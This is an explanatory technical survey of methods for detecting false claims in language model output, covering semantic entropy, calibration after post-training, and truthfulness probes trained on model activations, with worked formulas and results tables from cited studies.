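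The paper's own results support this reading. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the financial summaries, which is no better than guessing. A variant that measures how similar the answers are, without sorting them into groups, reached 0.75, so the grouping must have discarded some useful variation. But the same variant scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini, so finer comparison does not reliably fix the problem.

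Token probabilities recover part of what semantic entropy misses. The researchers combined the average entropy per token with a measure of how much the model's confidence varied from one sample to the next. Among the questions where all samples fell into one group, the typical score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers scored below the median right answer. A signal with no information would put 50% there, so it was quite useful on some datasets and useless on others. No threshold can separate a false answer from a true one if the model gives both every time with equal confidence. (A later section takes up why such errors occur.)

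Across all questions, the combined token score reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token for this model, which made the entropy part of the score zero, so the score depended only on how much confidence varied between samples. It still required at least ten answers per question.

An interface that returns only the probability of the chosen token probably leaves out information useful for flagging false claims. On finance and law questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini, using three candidates per token instead of one raised the AUROC of the token score from 0.62 to 0.72.

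Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal had the best result, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need labelled examples of correct and false answers from the subject being tested. Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

These AUROCs for semantic entropy are well below the 0.79 reported in 2024. The studies differ in their questions, models and grouping methods, so no single cause explains the gap. One possible cause is that newer models vary their answers less because of how companies train them.

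### Are the probabilities calibrated?

AUROC only measures ranking. A user would also like to know whether the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, answers with a token probability of 0.90 are right 90% of the time.

There is good reason to expect a base model, which has only been pretrained, to be calibrated. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text, and penalizes it by the negative log probability of the token that comes next. Suppose that on some type of question with two possible answers, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3$, or 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673, an easy improvement that training should make.

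In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to meanings. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were consistently well calibrated on this measure, across several model families and sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The theory requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons step by step may be unable to do this, and models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned this way.

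Calibration, the match between a model's token probabilities and how often it is right, broke down after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning on examples of good responses, and often reinforcement learning from human ratings. Kadavath and others (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 are usually cited for this effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured it on newer models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

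The researchers used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. If a model gave every answer a probability of 0.90 and 70% were right, the error would be 0.20. The researchers included the probabilities of all four options, not only that of the option the model chose.

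| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration came from the tuning, but putting the question in the chat format added to it. In each family, the larger model had the smaller calibration error after tuning. Six models are too few to tell whether this trend continues to the largest ones.

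Post-training also seems to change how models sample. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared how closely base and tuned models' samples match a distribution they were told to follow. The tuned models did worse in all three model families, although the base models weren't reliable either. One of the tuned models had no reinforcement learning from human ratings, so that stage can't be the only cause. In another family, OLMo-2, the problem grew with each stage of post-training. If a tuned model only modestly prefers one answer but gives it in nearly every sample, semantic entropy will underestimate the model's uncertainty.

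Rewording the question may expose some of a model's hidden uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that a question's phrasing affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. Sampling ten answers to a single phrasing would not reveal this sensitivity.

P(True), the method of asking the model to judge an answer, partly measures who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. The probability of "true" averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

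Poorly calibrated probabilities can still flag false claims well. Gabriel and Wang got their good results from tuned models. If tuning inflated every probability by the same rule, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. A user with enough questions whose answers are known could then measure how often answers given a probability of 0.95 are correct, and adjust the probabilities to match. The table suggests that one correction won't fit all models, and it may not fit all subjects either.

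Developers can also deal with the problem during training by using label smoothing. Instruction tuning normally pushes the probability of each token in the example response toward 1. Label smoothing sets a slightly lower target and spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this reduced calibration error on MMLU in all the models tested, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

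## How is a truthfulness probe built?

Token probabilities show only how the model rates the possible next tokens. To find out whether the activations behind them also carry information about truth, researchers collect claims they already know to be true or false and train a probe on the activations to tell the two groups apart.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
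2. Run the model over each statement. The model only has to process the text, not write any.
3. Store the activation at one chosen layer and token.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
5. Test the classifier on statements it has not seen.

Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's.

### What each choice changes

The choice of statements determines which differences, besides truth, a probe could use to tell the true ones from the false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated many of their statements from the template "The city of … is in …". If most statements ending in "China" had been true, a probe could have scored well by recognizing that word. Marks and Tegmark therefore picked the country for each false statement at random, in proportion to how often it appeared in the true ones.

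A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads, because early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, while the last ones largely serve to predict the next token. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compared five of the 32 layers in each of two Meta models. Their probe was most accurate at layer 20 in OPT-6.7b (71%, compared with 64% at the last layer) and at layer 16 in LLaMA2-7b (83%, compared with 71%). They compared the layers on the test statements, so the best figures are probably a little too high.

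To choose which token to read activations from, Marks and Tegmark tested which activations affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They ran the model on two texts that differed only in one city, so that one contained the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and the other the false statement that Chicago is. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the output shifted toward "TRUE". Copying had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the model's answer. They chose the full stop at the end of the statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, with true and false statements ending in "China" together.

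Text before a statement also affects the probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probe outputs often shifted when an unrelated sentence came before the statement. A probe trained on isolated sentences may therefore give a different output for the same statement in a conversation.

The simplest classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. A linear probe corresponds to a single direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. A small neural network can detect more complicated patterns but can also memorize more of its training data.

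If researchers split statements about cities at random, the same countries and the same template appear in both the training and test sets. Azaria and Mitchell used a stricter test, training on five topics and testing on a sixth. This guards against the mistake made by the engineers whose classifiers were meant to detect damage in bearings but learned to recognize particular bearings.

### Two formulas and four statements

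Logistic regression is the most common linear probe. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $p$ the probability that the statement is true. The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and a score of zero into 0.5. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

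where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This is the same kind of penalty as in pretraining.

The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and subtracts that of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

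Researchers first subtract the overall average from every activation, so that zero is the natural dividing line.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_1$ is 4 higher for a true statement than for a false one about the same city. The city's fame also affects both numbers. Compared with Maseru, Paris adds 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$.

| Statement | Activation | Difference of means, $4x_1$ | Logistic regression, $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ |
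|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 12 | 2 |
| Maseru is in Lesotho (true) | (1, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, 2) | −4 | −2 |
| Maseru is in Norway (false) | (−3, −2) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so $\theta$ is (4, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth in this model. Both probes classify all four statements correctly, but the difference-of-means score also depends on fame. Logistic regression gives $x_2$ a negative weight, which cancels the effect of fame, so both true statements get the same score. With the weights in the table, it assigns the true statements a 0.88 probability of being true and the false ones 0.12. Doubling the weights would change these to 0.98 and 0.02. When a probe separates the groups perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss, so programmers usually add a penalty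 to limit their size.

Suppose that the model now processes a true statement about a village far more obscure than Maseru, and the activation is (−1, −6). The difference-of-means score is −4, so that probe calls the statement false. Logistic regression gives it a score of 2 and calls it true. Marks and Tegmark deal with this problem by adding a correction,

$$p = \sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

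where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary among statements with the same truth value. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot, such as fame in this example. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data in which each group follows a bell curve of the same shape, the corrected probe and logistic regression find the same direction.

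They use the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, because fame might leave a different trace in a dataset about companies. They also argue that the uncorrected $\theta$ is the better guess at how the model represents truth. In the example, adding (4, 0) to the activation for "Paris is in Peru" gives exactly the activation for "Paris is in France". Adding a multiple of the logistic weights would alter the trace of fame too. (A later section covers experiments that make such changes inside real models.)

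### Learning from outside labels

The most direct approach is to train a probe to predict whether a statement is true according to an outside source. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table of facts and made false statements by taking a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

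The best averages over held-out topics were the 71% and 83% given above, compared with 50% for guessing. An identical classifier trained on the output of BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%, so the wording alone provided little information that carried over to a new topic. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when shown a few labelled examples and asked whether each statement was true. The model's activations evidently contained information that its answers did not, though OPT-6.7b was small and poor at following such requests.

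Accuracy varied widely by topic. For LLaMA2-7b, the probe was right on 92% of the statements about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training text contained more about cities. If so, the 69% partly reflects how much the model knew about chemistry. A probe can't detect knowledge the model lacks, so its accuracy against outside labels depends on the model's knowledge as well as the probe's quality.

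Marks and Tegmark tried to separate the two by using statements so simple that the model almost certainly knew whether they were true. Besides cities, the statements covered the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made further sets by inserting "not" or joining two statements with "and" or "or", partly because Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts.

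The negated sets also help distinguish truth from probability. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable as text. But after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, a completion that makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for the plain statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 non-factual text fragments that ended with either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on sets where the two diverge.

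In the two larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. This is stronger evidence than high accuracy on more number comparisons would be, because the two sets of statements share neither words nor structure. The difference-of-means probe was about as accurate as logistic regression in these models, but less accurate in the 7B model. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the simple, uncontroversial statements they used are also widely believed, so we can't tell from the results whether the probe detects truth or common belief.

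### Learning from consistency

People can't label answers as true or false when nobody knows the right answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that relies on logic instead of labels. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so the probabilities that "yes" and "no" are correct should add up to 1. The method looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows this rule, since few properties of a sentence other than its truth are likely to follow it.

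For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers make a pair of texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and store the activation for each. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

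$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2$$

Suppose $p^+$ is 0.8 and $p^-$ is 0.3. The consistency term is $(0.8 - 0.7)^2$, or 0.01, because the probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. The confidence term is $0.3^2$, or 0.09, so the total is 0.10. Without the confidence term, a probe that always output 0.5 would score a perfect 0. With it, that probe's total is 0.25, while a probe that output 0.95 and 0.05 would get only 0.0025. To answer the question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

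The loss is the same whether every true text scores 0.95 and every false one 0.05, or the reverse. Training therefore separates the texts into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. Choosing the higher figure uses the labels and prevents any result from falling below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the groups without labels.

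Contrast-Consistent Search was tested on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as labeling film reviews positive or negative and sorting news stories by topic. In these tests, a "true" statement is often one that gives a text the correct label. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The best method of asking the models directly was right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

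The loss function may not contribute much. Burns and colleagues also used a standard statistical technique to find the direction in which the differences between the two activations in each pair varied most, and this reached 70.1%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites the similarity of these results as a sign that much of the performance comes from the pairs. Within a pair, nearly everything is the same except the answer and its truth, so once the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" is removed, truth is a likely candidate for what remains, though a later section explains that there are others.

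Azaria and Mitchell consider the method impractical for checking a model's output, because somebody must first turn each claim into a question with two answers.

### Learning from the model's own uncertainty

A probe can also learn to predict how unsure the model is. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted the benefits of semantic entropy without having to generate ten extra answers each time. They generate those answers only while building the probe:

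1. Have the model answer a question, always choosing the most probable token, and store an activation.
2. Compute the semantic entropy from ten more answers.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", depending on which side of a threshold the entropy falls.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict this label from the activation.

The threshold splits the questions into two groups so that the entropies within each group are as similar as possible. If four questions had entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.50 and 2.00, the threshold would fall between 0.33 and 1.50. Nobody has to know the right answers, so any collection of questions can serve as training data.

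The researchers tested five models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. Probes applied at the end of a short answer predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They generally did best in later layers. Probes applied at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse. A program could therefore decline to answer a doubtful question, or look the answer up, before the model generates any text.

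These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts entropy, which is easier than predicting errors. The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes did better, with an average lead of 2 to 11 points of AUROC depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's activations than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Semantic entropy itself detected wrong answers better than either kind of probe.

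A semantic entropy probe also inherits a limitation of semantic entropy, which can't detect false answers that a model gives consistently. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to associate that activation with confidence.

### What a high accuracy can mean

A probe that is right 95% of the time may be detecting the model's own assessment of each statement, but it could also reach that score in two other ways.

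A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Marks and Tegmark found that a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights represents the size of numbers along a direction, although not on an even scale. If the activation for "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contains the sizes of both numbers, a linear probe could learn from the labels to subtract one from the other. The probe would then answer correctly even if the model had never compared them.

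Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem in grammar. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. No model has any reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

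$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on grammar, but over 21 points better at memorizing nonsense. Its accuracy on grammar is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer, but clearly more selective on its second.

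Other researchers agree that a control is needed but object to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the task is therefore pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task must come entirely from the probe. Its own probing method appeared to be the most selective by other tests, yet it got 74% of the random labels right.

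Azaria and Mitchell tested their truth probe by training it on shuffled true and false labels. It fitted 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. They conclude that the probe couldn't memorize the data. That seems too strong, since it had about 1.1 million weights for about 5,000 training statements, and they stopped training after five passes through the data. The test does show that five passes were too few for much memorization. In any case, memorizing statements would not help a probe on a topic it had never seen.

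The second possibility, a cue in the data, is harder to exclude. If true statements in a dataset tended to be longer than false ones, a probe that used only length would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that a model's activations encode truth, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, takes it to mean that they encode the property being probed.

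Kossen and colleagues seem to have found such a cue in their biomedical questions, on which their probe for Llama-2-7B did suspiciously well, even in early layers. Many of these were yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for answers to differ, so the probe could probably predict low entropy just by recognizing the type of question. On trivia questions, they checked for cues by adding a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimate of the model's uncertainty fell too. The probe had never seen such passages in training, so it is unlikely to have relied only on features of the question.

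If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can test this by shuffling the labels only among examples that share the cue. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For statements about cities, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels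 among statements that name the same country.

A cue can also come from the researchers' choice of wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied difference-of-means probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. He put the same tasks into 36 pairs of wordings, each with one prompt that announces a test and one that suggests ordinary use. Probes built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had almost identical directions, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Between probes built from different pairs, the cosine averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks couldn't remove this dependence on wording, but averaging over many wordings helped.

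Noël did not test truth probes, but he notes that researchers build them the same way. Marks and Tegmark's success in transferring a probe from statements about numbers to statements about Spanish words suggests that, in a large enough model, a truth direction can still work when the template changes. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, as they would if the activations reflected which number was bigger rather than which statement was true. They separated along the same direction in the 70B model.

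## How well do probes catch errors in text the model wrote itself?

Researchers wrote most of the statements that trained the probes in the last section, and some of the false ones are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" in Azaria and Mitchell's collection. But users need warnings about the false sentences that models write, which are usually more plausible because a model mostly picks tokens to which it gives a high probability.

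In one small test, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write text and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims, which three people checked. A probe trained on the prepared statements ranked these sentences fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.76, but its scores were generally too high, so the usual threshold of 0.5 classified only 62% of them correctly. A threshold of about 0.87, chosen on a separate part of the new sentences, raised this to 71%.

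### More plausible falsehoods

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated these experiments and got nearly the same results. They then rebuilt the test in two ways.

In the first, they kept the sentence templates but chose the false statements differently. For each fact, they put every alternative value from the table into the sentence and computed the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, based on its average log probability per token. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the least surprising tenth, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They drew the false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. Many false statements had a lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that only recognized probable text would have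 failed.

In the second, the model wrote the statements. The researchers asked it each question from part of TriviaQA ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained the probe on questions from all but one of the source quiz websites and tested it on questions from the remaining one.

| Statements tested (Llama 2-7B, layer 16) | Average accuracy |
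|---|---|
| Original statements | 83% |
| Plausible statements, probe trained on the original ones | 74% |
| Plausible statements, probe trained on plausible ones | 77% |
| The model's own answers to trivia questions | 59% |

Plausible falsehoods lowered the probe's accuracy by 6 to 9 points on average, but the effect varied by topic. A probe trained on plausible statements still correctly classified 93% of those about cities, but only 63% of those about animals. On the model's own answers, accuracy ranged from 54% to 65% depending on the website. Adjusting the threshold didn't help, and results with OPT-6.7b were no better.

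A user should expect a higher figure than 59% across everything a model writes. In ordinary use, some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, and a detector that can tell which is which will catch many errors. Servedio and colleagues removed this advantage by keeping only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. Their test therefore measures only whether the activations show which of a model's answers to the same question are right, and in these two small, old models they barely did. Semantic entropy would also be of little use on this test, since it gives every answer to a question the same score.

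### One direction, and where it stops working

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) asked how complicated a probe needs to be. They recorded activations from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prepared pairs that each had a correct and a false response to the same question or conversation. Their "mean shift" is the average activation of the false responses minus that of the correct ones. A difference-of-means probe uses the same direction, apart from its sign.

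| What the classifier could use | AUROC, average of nine combinations |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

One direction therefore provides about three quarters of the best probe's improvement over guessing. Performance falls to chance without that direction (last row), but this adds little evidence because the mathematics almost guarantees it. Once the two groups have the same average activation, logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving every statement the same score.

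Logistic regression can still use the other directions to cancel irrelevant influences, such as a city's fame in the earlier example with Paris and Maseru. The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 suggests that real probes benefit from such corrections.

Elaborate probes gain little over simple ones on prepared pairs. A small neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression, and none of twelve more complicated designs beat it. This may not hold for text that models write freely. Lee and colleagues note that Liang and Wang (2025) found neural networks outperformed linear probes on such text.

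A pilot experiment in the same paper shows how much the type of text matters. On prepared TruthfulQA answers, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-shift direction from those prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 answers that the model wrote itself, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that separated true from false in the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one from the prepared answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

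These results come from one model and one set of questions. With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, noise alone would also push the cosine toward zero. But noise in the second direction can't explain the AUROC of 0.477, because that test used only the first direction. The model's own answers may well contain a usable signal, but a developer looking for it should train the probe on those answers.

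### Before the answer or at the name itself

An answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and only a few of them may be wrong. Orgad and others reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that information about truth is strongest at the exact answer tokens. In "The capital of Saudi Arabia is the city of Jeddah, on the Red Sea", those are the tokens of "Jeddah". A probe that reads only the last token of the sentence may miss much of this information.

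Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this finding to train their probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They note that in a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Early in training, they train the probe to mark every token in a false phrase as false. Later, they train it to give a high score to at least one token in a false phrase and a low score to every token in a true one. The probe can then learn which tokens in the phrase indicate the error.

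Other researchers read the activations before the model has written anything. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains probes on every layer at the last token of the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens in different ways. HalluTracer uses the head in each layer that best separates true from false in the training data, then averages the scores over all layers. In all 18 comparisons, the average had an AUROC 0.5 to 5 points higher than the single layer chosen as best on the training data.

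| Benchmark | What the probe judges | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| TrueFalse (Azaria and Mitchell's statements) | A statement in the prompt | 0.95–0.99 |
| HELM | A statement in the prompt | 0.88–0.90 |
| HaluEval2 | A statement in the prompt | 0.81–0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | The answer the model is about to write | 0.71–0.81 |

The probe makes a prediction about the model's own text only in the last row. In the other rows, the claim is already in the prompt when the probe reads the activations. This difference may not be the only cause of the drop from 0.95 or more to 0.81 or less, because TruthfulQA also asks about common misconceptions, which are harder than the capitals and chemical elements in TrueFalse.

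A probe that reads the model's internal state before the first token of an answer can't distinguish between the answers the model might then give. If the same state can lead to either "Riyadh" or "Jeddah", the probe must give both the same score. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, which leaves one answer per question. Their probe estimates how likely the model is to answer the question wrongly.

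On short answers, the main advantage of a probe may be that it can warn of an error before the model starts writing. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures of output confidence had a higher AUROC than activation probes in every model with more than 410 million weights, but argues that probes are still useful because they work before generation and confidence measures can't. The claim about confidence measures seems too strong, because the model computes the probabilities for its first token from the activations at the end of the prompt. If the answer starts with the name or date in question, first-token confidence is available as early as the probe's result.

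### Long answers

A long answer mixes true and false claims, so one score for the whole text is not much help. Obeso and colleagues separately scored each name, date, place, citation or similar detail. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three other models thousands of requests for biographies, legal cases, references and explanations of specialized topics. Each request asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages errors.

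Having people label so much text would have been expensive, so the researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude picked out the entities, searched for evidence and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as false. They trained a linear probe on these labels, near the end of the network. They also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model to make its activations easier for the probe to classify.

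| AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead is large on long answers, including those to the HealthBench questions, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Token probabilities are less informative in long answers because the text can often continue in several true ways. After "Her novels include", for example, many titles would be correct, so a wide spread of probabilities doesn't mean that the next title is doubtful. The simple measures did better on trivia questions, which usually have one answer. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy even beat the linear probe on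 trivia, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.92.

The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained on about 25,000 labelled texts, while perplexity and entropy need no training. The type of training text matters too. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text.

Claude's labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

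Suppose that 200 of 1,000 entities are really false. At those error rates, the labels would mark 161 of the 200 as false, along with 126 of the 800 true ones. A perfect detector would then flag 161 of the 287 entities labelled false and 39 of the 713 labelled true, which gives an AUROC of only about 0.75. Changing the share of false entities could raise this to about 0.82 at most.

The probes scored 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact for Llama-3.3-70B. Either Claude made fewer mistakes on the models' answers than on the altered passages, or the probes learned to predict some of its mistakes. The probes could have predicted them by recognizing obscure names. If there is little about a real person on the web, Claude finds too little information, and the name counts as false.

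Even measured against these labels, the probes miss many unsupported entities. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of supported entities in LongFact, the linear probe catches 65% of the unsupported ones, the LoRA version 72%, and entropy 30%. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how many entities are false, which a later section covers. The method is not designed to catch false relations between real things, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling, though the labels sometimes cover a whole phrase when no single name is wrong.

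Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to cut off an answer and replace it with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Without this intervention, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the remaining answers were more often correct, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this impractical.

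Running a linear probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Labelling the training text is the expensive part, although text labelled for one model also works for training a probe on another. Unlike linear probes, LoRA adapters can change what the model writes. With a penalty for such changes, Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy on MMLU and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

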